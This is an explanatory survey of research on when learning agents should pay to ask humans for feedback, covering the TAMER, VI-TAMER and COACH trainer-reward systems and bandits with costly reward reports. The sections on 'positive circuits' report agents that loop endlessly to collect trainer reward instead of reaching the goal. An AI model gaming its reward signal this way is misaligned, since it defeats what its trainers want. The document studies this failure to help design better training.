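# When a long-running agent should ask people what they want and when it should act

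## Deciding what to do and whether to ask

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses one action after another to reach a goal, such as controlling a robot arm, playing a game or booking travel. People set the goal but can seldom describe it completely in advance, so the agent starts with only a partial idea of what they want. It can find out more by asking. Researchers call each request to a human a query. The agent may request a score for something it did, a comparison of two results, an answer to a question or a demonstration. Queries take people's time. Acting on a guess does not, but the agent may then spend months on work that nobody values. Whether it is better to ask or to guess depends on how good the guess is, how much time the query takes and, to a large degree, how long the agent will keep using the answer.

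Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a medical trial in which the two treatments are cheap, but having doctors judge whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the two treatments' average results is tiny. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but the standard mathematics of such trials doesn't include that cost.

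### Two choices at each step

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In the ordinary version the agent sees the reward after every action, free of charge. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that they first presented at a 2016 workshop, changed one thing. At each step their agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to see the reward for it. Seeing it costs a fixed amount c, the query cost. Over T steps the agent tries to maximise

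total = sum over all steps of (reward − c × query),

where "query" is 1 if the agent paid to look at that step and 0 if it did not.

The agent's total reward includes rewards that it never saw, since people can dislike a result even if nobody asks them about it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops observing rewards, but its task stays the same because the supervisor would still have given the same rewards.

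An agent can see the effects of its actions, such as a door opening or a file changing, but it has to use a query to find out whether anyone is pleased. Krueger and colleagues point out that the agent can therefore learn how its environment works without using any queries, and that in some situations it should do this first so that it can choose its later questions better. They also point out that trying an option that looks second-best makes no sense unless the agent also asks how good the result was, whereas in ordinary trial and error, trying the option is enough to find out.

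This small change breaks some standard exploration methods. Under "optimism", an agent assumes each uncertain option is about as good as it could plausibly be, and so ends up trying it. Under "Thompson sampling", it draws one guess at random from the possibilities that fit the evidence and acts as if that guess were true. Either way, the agent plans as though it already knew the rewards, so it has no reason to accept a penalty to see them, and Schulze and Evans show that it never queries. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which a button switches monitoring on and off. With monitoring on, the agent sees its rewards but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell with monitoring off and never press the button, but the agent can discover this only by pressing it first.

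Recent models have the same basic structure. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent decides at each step whether to query the person. Each query carries a penalty that represents the person's limited time and attention, and total feedback is capped. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), the agent can request a human comparison of two actions at a penalty of c, and does so only when its two best options look about equally good.

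Krueger and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the person answers at once and that the agent can ask only about what it is doing now. They concede that keeping a person on call has its own cost. The cost c also has to be in the same units as the reward, so somebody must decide how much reward a minute of human attention is worth. The agent may also never be able to observe some rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues mention supervisors who are never available in the evening. After enough attempts to observe such a reward, their agent assumes the worst about it, which is safe but may lead it to pass up something good.

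### The basic terms

The simplest setting for these questions is a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know, and its choices do not change the situation. The medical trial is an example. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action yields a reward and also moves the agent to a new state, so whether a robot turns left now affects which rooms it can reach next. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state.

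The horizon, T, is the number of steps or rounds over which the agent's results count. Some models have no last step and instead use a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This equals the value of 10 undiscounted steps when γ is 0.9, and 100 when γ is 0.99.

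Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, define regret for bandits as the difference between the reward the agent collected and what it would have collected had it known the best option from the start. Krueger and colleagues add query costs to this measure. They compare the agent with an ideal one that picks the best option and never queries, so even an agent that chooses its questions perfectly has some regret.

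A reward model is a learned function that predicts how people would rate behaviour. It can stand in for people where nobody has given a rating, but its accuracy depends on the ratings it learned from. *PB$^2$* (2025) shows that in a two-dimensional navigation task, a single agent's paths cluster in high-reward regions and explore little, so people who judge only those paths reveal little about behaviour in other regions.

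The value of information is the expected gain in future reward from knowing an answer before choosing. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013), a paper on medical diagnosis from a 1991 conference, describes it as the most a decision maker would pay to see a piece of evidence. The value is zero if no possible answer would change the choice. The agent should ask if the value is greater than the reward it would lose by asking.

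### Option A or option B

Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways. Option A gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and the agent knows this. Option B is new. It gives 1 per step if people like it and 0 if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. The agent sees no rewards as it works, but before its first choice it can ask one question about B and get a perfectly accurate answer. Asking reduces its total reward by 1.

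An agent that does not ask should choose A, which earns 0.6 a step, because B earns only 0.5 a step on average. Over T steps, it earns 0.6T. An agent that asks has a 50% chance of learning that B earns 1 a step, in which case it chooses B. Otherwise it chooses A. Its average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 a step, or 0.8T − 1 in total after subtracting 1 for the question. Asking is better when the extra 0.2T is more than 1, which means T must be more than 5. Over 4 steps, the agent that does not ask earns 2.4 and the agent that asks earns 2.2 on average. Over 100 steps, they earn 60 and 79.

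With a discount factor in place of a horizon, the answer is worth 0.2/(1 − γ). That exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.8.

Regret makes the reason plain. An agent that knew the truth about B for nothing would average 0.8 a step. The silent agent falls behind it by 0.2 at every step, without end. The asking agent falls behind by 1, once. (With less reliable answers one question may not do, and a longer horizon can justify more of them.)

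In ordinary trial and error, the agent in this example would see each reward it earned, so it could try B once and then choose. It would expect 0.5 on that step and 0.8 on each later one, which beats staying with A if at least 2 steps remain. Now suppose, as in the model of Krueger and colleagues, that the agent sees B's reward only if it tries B and also accepts a deduction of 1 from its total. Its expected total over T steps is then 0.8T − 1.3, so trying B beats staying with A only if at least 7 steps remain. If the agent tries B without accepting the deduction, it gives up 0.1 on average and learns nothing.

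Delay also matters, because if the answer takes three steps to arrive and the agent works on A meanwhile, the horizon must exceed 8. The example also assumes that people's view of B never changes. If their view does change, the relevant horizon is the time until the answer is out of date, however long the agent runs.

### Three shortcomings that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject use "myopic" for two different faults, and a separate fault often gets mixed up with both.

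**Valuing only the next reward.** Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* calls an agent myopic if it heavily discounts future reward. The extreme case is a discount factor of 0, which UT Austin researchers used in TAMER, a framework for training agents by human reward alone. This discourages exploration because a query lowers reward now and raises it later. In the A-or-B example, a learner with a discount factor of 0 weighs a benefit of 0.2 against a penalty of 1, so it declines to ask even if it will run for a million steps. If the report arrives only after the action, the learner will not accept any penalty for asking. TAMER does not penalize its agent for feedback, but the agent still will not accept a low-reward step now to reach a higher reward later.

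**Counting the benefit of only one more answer.** The one-step value of information is the benefit an agent expects from one more answer, assuming it can ask nothing afterwards. That benefit can still cover the agent's whole future. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues) describes its method as "myopic in exploration but long-term in exploitation". The method estimates how much one answer would improve the agent's long-term performance, and the agent asks if that improvement outweighs the downside of asking. This can lead the agent to ask too little, because one answer is often too weak to change its choice even when several together would help enough to justify asking.

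A small change to the A-or-B example shows this. Suppose each answer is right six times in ten, independently of the others. One favourable answer raises the chance that B is good from 0.5 to 0.6, which only makes B worth as much as A, so switching gains nothing. After an unfavourable answer the agent stays with A. One answer is therefore worth zero at any horizon, and an agent that goes by the one-step value never asks the first question. After two favourable answers, the chance that B is good is about 0.69, which makes B the better choice. Two favourable answers come up 26% of the time, so the pair is worth 0.024 a step. An agent that asks the second question only after a favourable first answer loses 1.5 on average to asking and comes out ahead from 63 steps on.

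The same problem also occurs outside human feedback. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012), on search in game trees, reports that a single sample often has a one-step value of zero because no outcome could change the current best move. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* gives the general reason, which is that each extra measurement reliably adds less than the last only after enough measurements have been made. *Learning to select computations* (2017), on programs that decide how long to go on computing, treats the one-step value as a lower bound on the value of the best sequence of computations and the value of perfect information as an upper bound. In the noisy example, those bounds are 0 and 0.2 a step, so they give little guidance.

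It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Cohn and colleagues let an agent ask two questions in small test problems, choosing each by its one-step value. In two of four tests it did better than the best fixed pair of questions, and in the others it fell short by about 6% at most. But their simulated operator always gave complete and correct answers, which are the most likely to change a choice on their own. An agent can also overvalue a question if it ignores what it will learn without asking. For one query the method predicted a gain of 0.0212, but the query added only 0.0164 when the agent later received one further piece of information unasked, and 0.0121 when it received two.

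**Learning the goal separately from acting.** An agent that plans whole series of questions may still try to finish learning what people want before it starts the real work. This can make its exploration worse because it asks about things its actions cannot affect, and chooses its questions before it knows which situations it will meet. Schulze and Evans give the example of a path that forks only at the end. The agent must pass through every earlier state whatever it does, so the rewards there don't affect its choice. It should therefore query only at the fork, whereas an agent trying to learn the full reward function would query at every state.

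Cohn and colleagues also tested when an agent should ask. In a grid of nine states, an agent with one question about where its actions lead gained 0.715 on average if it asked at the outset, and 0.869 if it waited until the answer could affect its next action. When the question was about rewards, the gain was 1.23 whether or not the agent waited.

So asking first is sometimes right, as it clearly is in the A-or-B example. It also makes the mathematics easier. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, assume that the agent decides only after it has finished asking questions, which they call simpler than mixing questions with other actions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, address the harder problem. They treat the assistant and its user as two players in a game where the assistant has to act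 while still unsure of the user's goal.

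## Robots and game players trained by human reward alone

Unlike the agent in the A-or-B example, the first agents that people trained with a reward button could not decide whether to ask. A person watched and pressed a key to approve or disapprove, and the agent learned only from those key presses. How well such an agent explores depends on what the person rewards and how the agent uses those rewards. Most of the work described here dates from 2008 to 2021 and used video games, small mazes and simple robots.

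The central system is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008.

### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone (2014) outline TAMER's design in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. The trainer has two keys, worth +1 and −1, and presses faster to give stronger feedback. Because people take a moment to react, the agent may have moved on to another action before the trainer presses a key. TAMER therefore splits the feedback from each press among the agent's recent actions, according to how long people usually take to respond.

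In the maze experiments, a step lasted about 0.8 seconds, and the program assumed that the trainer responded after a delay of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds, with all delays in that range equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses +1 a quarter of a second after a new step begins. The trainer is then responding to something that happened between 0.15 seconds before the new step and 0.10 seconds into it, so the program assigns 0.6 of the press to the earlier action and 0.4 to the new one.

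Next, the program fits a reward model to these numbers. The model covers every action in every state, including actions the agent has never tried. Recent presses count for more, because trainers seem to change their standards as a session goes on.

The agent then picks an action. If s is the current state and R̂ is the reward model, it takes

the action a with the highest R̂(s, a).

The formula has no term for what happens afterwards, so the discount factor is 0.

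### The case for looking one step ahead

An agent that maximises only immediate human reward can still take account of long-term consequences, because the person may have considered them when giving the reward. For example, someone who watches a robot turn towards a door may press the reward button because the door leads to the kitchen. If the agent also added up future presses, it would count those consequences more than once.

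The design also makes the agent much easier to program, because with a discount factor of 0 it only has to predict a number from examples, and researchers have good tools for that. It needs no model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. People have trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and to balance a pole.

Other researchers had also used low discount factors, although nobody had remarked on it. Knox and Stone checked earlier projects, in some cases by writing to the researchers, and found values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning rarely uses values below 0.9. One project on a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted about 13% as much as an immediate one.

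The drawback is that the agent explores little. Suppose a TAMER agent stands at a fork. The trainer has usually rewarded it for going left, so the model predicts +1 for that. It has never gone right, and the model predicts 0 for that. The agent would go left every time, even if the right-hand path led to a place where the trainer had rewarded it heavily, because the model gives the turn no credit for later rewards. The agent will try the right-hand path only if the trainer punishes it for going left until the predicted reward for going left falls below 0.

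The trainer has to do the agent's exploring for it, which Knox and Stone call micromanagement. The shortest route through their maze takes 19 moves, and the trainer has to make the correct move look best at each one. Anyone who rates chat replies one at a time has a similar job, since they must judge where each reply will lead. Letting the agent ask questions would not help by itself, because for this agent the one-step value of information is zero if the answer arrives after the action.

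Giving constant feedback is also tiring. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, review attempts to replace the button with recordings of the trainer's brain activity, which changes in a characteristic way within about half a second of the trainer seeing a mistake. This could save trainers from having to press a button, but they would still have to watch the agent.

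### Why a longer view made things worse

The obvious remedy is to raise the discount factor, so that the trainer can reward the goal and leave the agent to work out the route. If something blocked that route, the agent could find another, perhaps a better one than the trainer knew.

A problem with human reward is that people tend to give more positive than negative reward, even when the agent performs badly. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers did this in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone looked at 46 of their own earlier trainers, 27 on Tetris and 19 on a driving task. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear 10 lines a game gave mostly positive reward.

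Now suppose that a trainer gives +1 at every step, and that the task ends when the agent reaches the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that finishes in 5 steps collects

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9.

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gets a reward of 1 per step for walking in circles forever collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so it has a reason to avoid the goal. To make finishing worthwhile, the trainer would have to give more than 100 for the last step alone. That threshold falls to about 3.3 with a discount factor of 0.7, while no finite reward is enough with a discount factor of 1.

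Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. A positive circuit is any loop the agent can repeat that earns more reward than punishment each time. The trainer can prevent the problem only by making sure no such loop exists, which requires praising and scolding in an unnatural way.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone tested the idea in 2012 with two experiments. The first used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had earlier trained TAMER agents on this task. Knox and Stone froze the 19 reward models and had a different learning program maximise the predicted reward at 15 discount factors, with 4,000 attempts each and a limit of 400 steps per attempt. All 19 models produced the worst possible final performance at a discount factor of 1, and 18 did at 0.99. Yet with every model, the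 car collected more predicted reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. They watched five of the cars at a discount factor of 1, and all five were going in loops.

Those people had trained agents that looked only one step ahead, and they may have adapted their feedback accordingly. In the second experiment, people therefore trained the agent live at the discount factor under test. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept data from 42 of them. Each trainer taught a cartoon robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. A session ended when the robot had reached the water 5 times or taken 300 steps.

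Success fell as the discount factor rose. The number of robots that reached the water all 5 times differed significantly between discount factors of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.0325), but not between 0 and 0.7 (p = 0.44). Each group had only 7 to 10 trainers, so the exact discount factor at which success starts to fall is uncertain. The reward models give more direct evidence of the cause, since 35 of the 42 contained at least one positive circuit.

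Trainers did adapt to the discount factor. At 0, all of them gave mostly positive reward. At 0.99 and 1, most gave mostly negative reward, and the agents that never reached the water were those with the most generous trainers. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Constant punishment can work in this maze because the agent's quickest way to stop losing reward is to finish. Designers can't rely on that in general, since some tasks can also end in failure.

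### Sending the agent back to the start

The robot in the maze used TAMER to model the trainer's reward, but it chose its moves by planning ahead. In 2013 Knox and Stone named this program VI-TAMER, after value iteration, a standard planning method. Value iteration keeps an estimate V(s) of how much future reward each state offers, and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of R̂(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state).

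The program applied this update to all 30 cells about 40 times during each step. If the trainer rewards the robot at the water, the value spreads backwards from cell to cell until it reaches the start. An unfamiliar cell can then have a high value because of what lies beyond it, which isn't possible in TAMER. But the program needs advance information about where each action leads.

Knox and Stone then made one change to the task. When the robot reached the water, the program moved it back to the start and treated this as an ordinary step, so the task never ended for the robot. Researchers call this a continuing task, and they call one that ends and starts again an episodic task.

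The earlier arithmetic shows why this helps. If the trainer gives +1 for everything, circling and repeatedly walking to the goal are both worth 100. If the goal is 5 steps from the start and the trainer gives one extra point there, repeated trips to the goal are worth about 119.6. In a continuing task, adding the same amount to every reward never changes which policy is best, so a trainer's general tendency to give positive reward does no harm.

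They repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Success no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99, and the group at 0.99 had the highest share of robots that reached the water all 5 times, though by a small margin. The only comparison close to significance was between 0.99 and 1 (p = 0.057), and a discount factor of 1 makes little sense in a task without an end. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time anyone has successfully used live human reward to train an agent that gives real weight to the distant future.

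Robots learned the route about equally well at all discount factors below 1, but those trained at 0.99 generally coped better when the task changed. Knox and Stone first started the robots that had learned the route from 10 cells off the best path. Of the 19 trained at 0.99, 18 reached the water from all 10 cells, and robots trained at lower discount factors generally did worse. Knox and Stone then blocked the best path two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 found another way to the water, compared with one of 14 trained at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7.

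This is good evidence that the far-sighted robots had learned where the water was, while most of the others had learned a list of moves. The researchers acknowledge that the first test has a weakness, because robots in different groups may have practiced different amounts in the cells off the path. Even at 0.99, about half the robots failed when the path was blocked.

### When the agent plans only nearby

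A program can update 30 cells many times a second. Realistic tasks have far too many states for that, so most learning programs concentrate on states the agent could reach soon. Knox and Stone built a version called aVI-TAMER, which at each step simulates possible 40-move paths from the robot's current position and updates only the states along them.

In the continuing maze, with a discount factor of 0.99, robots using aVI-TAMER took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, while robots using VI-TAMER took 70. There were 19 trainers in one group and 22 in the other, and the difference was highly significant. aVI-TAMER also made fewer updates per step, but the researchers doubt that this explains the difference, since four times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one move.

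The suspected cause is again that trainers give mostly positive rewards. Every state starts with a value of 0, and the values of states near the robot rise because those states get many updates. Distant states stay at 0, so the robot stays where it is. The trainer can only reward moves near the water once the robot gets there, but the robot needs those rewards to learn to go there.

This is an exploration failure, and the standard remedy would be optimism, which here means starting all the values high. Knox and Stone give two reasons why this is hard with a human trainer. An optimistic agent tries nearly everything, including things the trainer has just punished, so it seems to ignore the trainer and wears them out. The reward model also changes with every press. If the program resets its values to optimistic ones each time, it loses what it has learned. If it does so only at the beginning,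 the optimism soon stops having any effect. In the 2014 article, they suggest starting the reward model at an estimate of the trainer's average reward, but they did not test this.

Making the task continuing helped much less here. In the maze, aVI-TAMER did about equally well in both versions. With the 19 frozen models from the car task and another program that mainly updates nearby states, the continuing version was better at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. But performance still got steadily worse as the discount factor rose above 0.7, and it was especially poor above 0.9.

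Another 59 trainers used a maze with a pit that was closer to the start than the water. Constant punishment fails in the episodic version of this maze, because the robot can end the punishment sooner by jumping into the pit. VI-TAMER in a continuing task again did best. But in the episodic task, aVI-TAMER reached the water 10 times more often than VI-TAMER did (p = 0.037). Knox and Stone think this is because aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, was worse at finding positive circuits. A weaker planner can therefore do better when the agent has the wrong objective.

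Their advice in 2014 was to use low discount factors for practical applications and to keep high ones for research.

### What a press of the button means

All of these results depend on what the trainer's number is supposed to stand for. Suppose a robot turns left at a fork and will reach the kitchen two moves later, which is worth 10. Turning right would lead to something worth 4. Ignore discounting. The turn itself achieves nothing, so if feedback is an immediate reward, the left turn should get 0. If feedback is an action value, meaning the total that the action leads to, it should get 10. The feedback could also be an advantage, which is the action's value minus the value of what the agent would normally do:

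A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the action value and V is the average value of the agent's present behaviour in that state. A robot that usually turns right should then get +6 for turning left. Once it always turns left, it should get 0.

TAMER treats feedback roughly as an action value, while VI-TAMER treats it as a reward and adds it up. This difference gives another way to understand positive circuits. If trainers are giving action values, a planner that adds them up counts the value of reaching the kitchen at every step on the way, so it can raise the total by taking longer to get there.

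MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people give something closer to advantages. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. The dog followed a script. On its first two walks, it went straight through the green squares ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright") or took the shortest permitted route ("good"). On the third walk, it always took the detour. Participants rated each move on a slider from −50 to 50.

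Everyone rated the same first move of the third walk, but the average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The first group differed significantly from the other two. So people judge an action partly by comparing it with what the agent did earlier, and a program built on the assumption that their standards are fixed will misinterpret their ratings.

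However, people's feedback only roughly matches advantages. If the match were exact, a dog that always takes the detour would get 0 for taking it again, but people gave it −18.3 on average. They seem to have also been comparing the detour with the best route, or to have lost patience.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning program around the advantage reading and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It has no reward model. COACH chooses actions at random according to a set of probabilities, and each press changes those probabilities directly. A positive press makes the recent actions more likely in that situation and a negative one makes them less likely. The size of the change is

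learning rate × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability ÷ that probability),

where the gradient says how each of the program's settings affects the probability. If the feedback really is the advantage, these changes on average improve the agent's long-term reward until it reaches a policy that no small change would improve. COACH itself never looks ahead, so it relies on the trainer for that, much as TAMER does. It tries alternatives only because its choices are partly random, and it does so less and less as it becomes sure of an action.

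On a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the other two, which the trainer had built up from parts. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. In one demonstration, the trainer rewarded the robot with many rapid presses for staying still near a ball, and later gave it a single press for doing the same. TAMER treated the single press as a lower rating and reduced its prediction, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any positive press strengthens the behaviour. The trainer in these trials was one of the paper's authors and knew how COACH worked, so the comparison doesn't show how either program would do with ordinary users.

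Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on a poor policy if trainers' feedback means something other than what it assumes. One reason is that it ignores the discount factor. In their five-state example, the best choice is to go left for discount factors above 0.6 and right for those below, but COACH behaves as if the factor were always 1. Their version, E-COACH, gives less weight to feedback that comes later in an attempt. They prove that it converges when feedback is an immediate reward, an advantage or a mark for each action (1 if the trainer would have done the same and 0 if not).

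They also ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard method that learns long-term values from immediate rewards, on a 10-by-10 grid. Each program had 150 attempts of up to 1,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 runs. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with right-or-wrong marks, badly with immediate rewards and unevenly with advantages. Its failure with immediate rewards is expected from its design, since a program that looks only one step ahead cannot use feedback that leaves out the future. This may matter little in practice, because Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people seldom give such feedback.

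The proof for right-or-wrong marks has a gap. It assumes that an agent which always does the right thing collects 1 at every step forever, but in a task with an end the marks stop at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that repeatedly steps away from the goal and back again gets a 1 on every second step, which is worth about 50, while finishing in 5 correct steps is worth 4.9. Shah and colleagues still report good results with such marks, but the feedback in their tests followed exact formulas, and human trainers are less consistent.

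## Choosing between options when each reward report costs money

A trainer with a reward button has to watch the agent all the time. If the agent could choose when to ask, the trainer could do other things between questions, but the agent would need a rule for how many reward reports to buy. Such a rule is easiest to work out in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options.

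*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) gives content moderation as an example. A program has to decide about a message immediately, before a person can look at it, and it finds out whether it was right only if somebody pays a person to check.

They use Krueger and colleagues' model with T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, so regret again includes the fee c for every report the agent buys. The agent knows c and T but not the options' average rewards. In the medical trial, where each evaluation costs £5,000, c would be 0.1 if a recovery were worth £50,000.

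### How many reports to buy

Ordinary bandit algorithms get every reward report for free. A standard optimistic one, UCB (upper confidence bound), keeps a range of plausible average rewards for each option and picks the option whose range reaches highest. UCB and similar algorithms lose at most about K√n in total over n rounds, where K is a constant that depends on the algorithm and the number of options. Their average loss per round is therefore at most about K/√n. The square root appears because halving the error in an average of random results takes four times as many results.

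Tucker and colleagues turn any such algorithm into one for paid reports, which they call Fixed-N. The agent buys a report in each of the first n rounds and none after that. They assume that its average loss per round is no higher once it stops asking than it was before, which is reasonable because by then it has all n reports to go on. Total regret is then at most

cn + TK/√n.

The first term is the fees, and the second is the cost of poor choices over all T rounds. More reports raise the first and lower the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to n is zero:

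c − (TK/2) × n^(−3/2) = 0, so n = (TK/2c)^(2/3).

With this n, the cost of poor choices is exactly twice the fees, and the sum comes to 3cn, or about

1.89 × c^(1/3) × K^(2/3) × T^(2/3).

Setting K and c to 1 gives these figures:

| Rounds (T) | Reports bought | Share of rounds | Bound on regret | Bound if reports are free (√T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% | 189 | 32 |
| 8,000 | 252 | 3.15% | 756 | 89 |
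| 64,000 | 1,008 | 1.6% | 3,024 | 253 |

When the horizon grows eightfold, the agent buys four times as many reports, which means it buys them in half as large a share of its rounds. A longer horizon justifies more reports because each one improves all later choices, but not eight times as many, because each additional report improves those choices by less. Raising the fee eightfold cuts the number of reports to a quarter and doubles the bound.

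The last column comes from the same formula. As *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material* (2023) points out, the best n goes to infinity as the fee goes to zero, but the agent can't buy more than one report per round. With n = T and c = 0, the bound is K√T, the usual result for bandits. The agent should buy every report when c is below K/(2√T), which is about 0.016 for K = 1 and T = 1,000.

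Setting K to 1 simplifies the arithmetic but makes the method look less expensive than it is. Tucker and colleagues took K from the theory, which gives about 37 in one of their tests, with two options, 10,000 rounds and a fee of 1. With that value, the agent buys about 3,200 reports, compared with 292 if K is 1. The formula is a better guide to how the number of reports should change with the horizon than to the number itself.

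### The hardest options to tell apart

A cleverer method might seem able to beat T^(2/3), but Tucker and colleagues prove that none can in the worst case. The reason has to do with how far apart the options are. Suppose the better of two options earns Δ more per round on average. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/Δ² reports, which cost c/Δ². Choosing the wrong one for the whole task costs TΔ. The two are equal when

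c/Δ² = TΔ, so Δ = (c/T)^(1/3).

With a fee of 1 per report and 1,000 rounds, the hardest gap between two options' average rewards is 0.1. The agent loses about 100 whether it pays to find the better option or picks the worse one. A gap of 0.3 is easier because 11 reports are enough to find the better option, while picking the worse one would lose 300. If the gap is 0.01, the agent should just pick an option, since finding the better one would take 10,000 reports and picking the worse one loses only 10.

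The proof uses coins to make this exact. The agent chooses among several coins and earns 1 for each head. One coin lands heads slightly more often than the others, with probability (1 + ε)/2. In an imaginary comparison case, every coin is fair, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them and must give most of them a small share of the tosses. If the agent buys n reports, the probability of anything it does differs by at most ε√n between the two cases. Unless it buys many reports, it will therefore often neglect the good coin in the real case too. If ε is (c/T)^(1/3), the agent loses an amount of order c^(1/3)T^(2/3) whether it buys many reports or few. This argument requires more than six coins, but *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves a similar bound for two or more options.

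With free reports, regret grows as √T because the agent loses less while finding out which option is better. It loses only Δ each time it tries the worse option and needs about 1/Δ² tries to tell the two apart, so it loses about 1/Δ in total. That equals TΔ, the loss from choosing the worse option every time, when Δ = 1/√T, and the loss is then √T. With a fee, each report costs at least c however close the options are. Krueger and colleagues had already classed bandits with paid reports as "hard" and ordinary bandits as "easy" under a general classification of learning with incomplete feedback. Its four classes are "trivial" (no regret), "easy" (√T), "hard" (T^(2/3)) and "hopeless" (regret in proportion to T).

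### When one option is clearly better

In the worst case, the difference in average reward between the options shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The difference between two actual treatments doesn't depend on the number of patients, so the agent needs far fewer reports than in the worst case.

Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021), in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that if a single option is best, an agent acting over T rounds can distinguish it from one that earns Δ less with a number of reports of order ln T/Δ². An agent that does well on every such problem needs at least that order of reports. The number grows with ln T because a wrong choice affects more rounds when the horizon is longer, so the agent has to be more certain. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 rounds raises ln T from 6.9 to 9.0, so the agent needs 30% more reports for a fixed gap, compared with four times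 as many in the worst case.

The two results are consistent because both contain 1/Δ². If Δ is (c/T)^(1/3), then 1/Δ² is (T/c)^(2/3), which is the worst-case count. For a fixed gap, the agent does better to guess when the task is shorter than about c/Δ³ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a gap of 0.1 and a fee of 1, that is 1,000 rounds. In a much longer task, the agent should find out which option is best, and after that extra rounds add little to the cost.

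The agent also pays for reports on the best option. In an ordinary bandit, choosing the best option adds no regret, so the regret formula leaves it out. Schur and colleagues show that when each report carries a fee c, the regret for a fixed set of gaps grows as ln T times a sum with one term per option. The term for each inferior option is (Δ + c)/Δ², where Δ is the gap between its average reward and the best option's. The term for the best option is c/Δ², where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With two options, a gap of 0.2 and a fee of 1, the terms are 30 and 25, so nearly half the regret comes from paying for reports on the best option.

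The agent can lose this saving if two options tie for best. Merlis and colleagues prove that a logarithmic number of reports is then no longer enough, because the agent can never rule out that one option is very slightly better. It can also lose the saving by fixing a small number of reports in advance because theory says a logarithmic number is enough. Suppose the agent allows itself ln T reports, split equally between two options whose average rewards differ by 0.1 and whose individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The lower bound proved by Merlis and colleagues implies that the agent would keep choosing the worse option at least a quarter of the time until it had completed about 72 billion rounds.

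The agent has to decide from what it has seen when to stop buying reports. Merlis and colleagues' algorithm, BuFALU, compares the two leading options and buys a report on whichever it knows less about. It stops buying when the options' plausible ranges no longer overlap or when the possible gain is below a set tolerance. In a test of 100,000 rounds with two options that always paid 1 and 0, BuFALU bought about 1/150 as many reports as the other methods and lost about four times as much reward, which is worthwhile if a report costs more than 0.0025 units of reward. The saving disappeared when they added a second option that always paid 1. Fixed rewards make the first case unusually easy, but Merlis and colleagues report similar findings for five options with random rewards.

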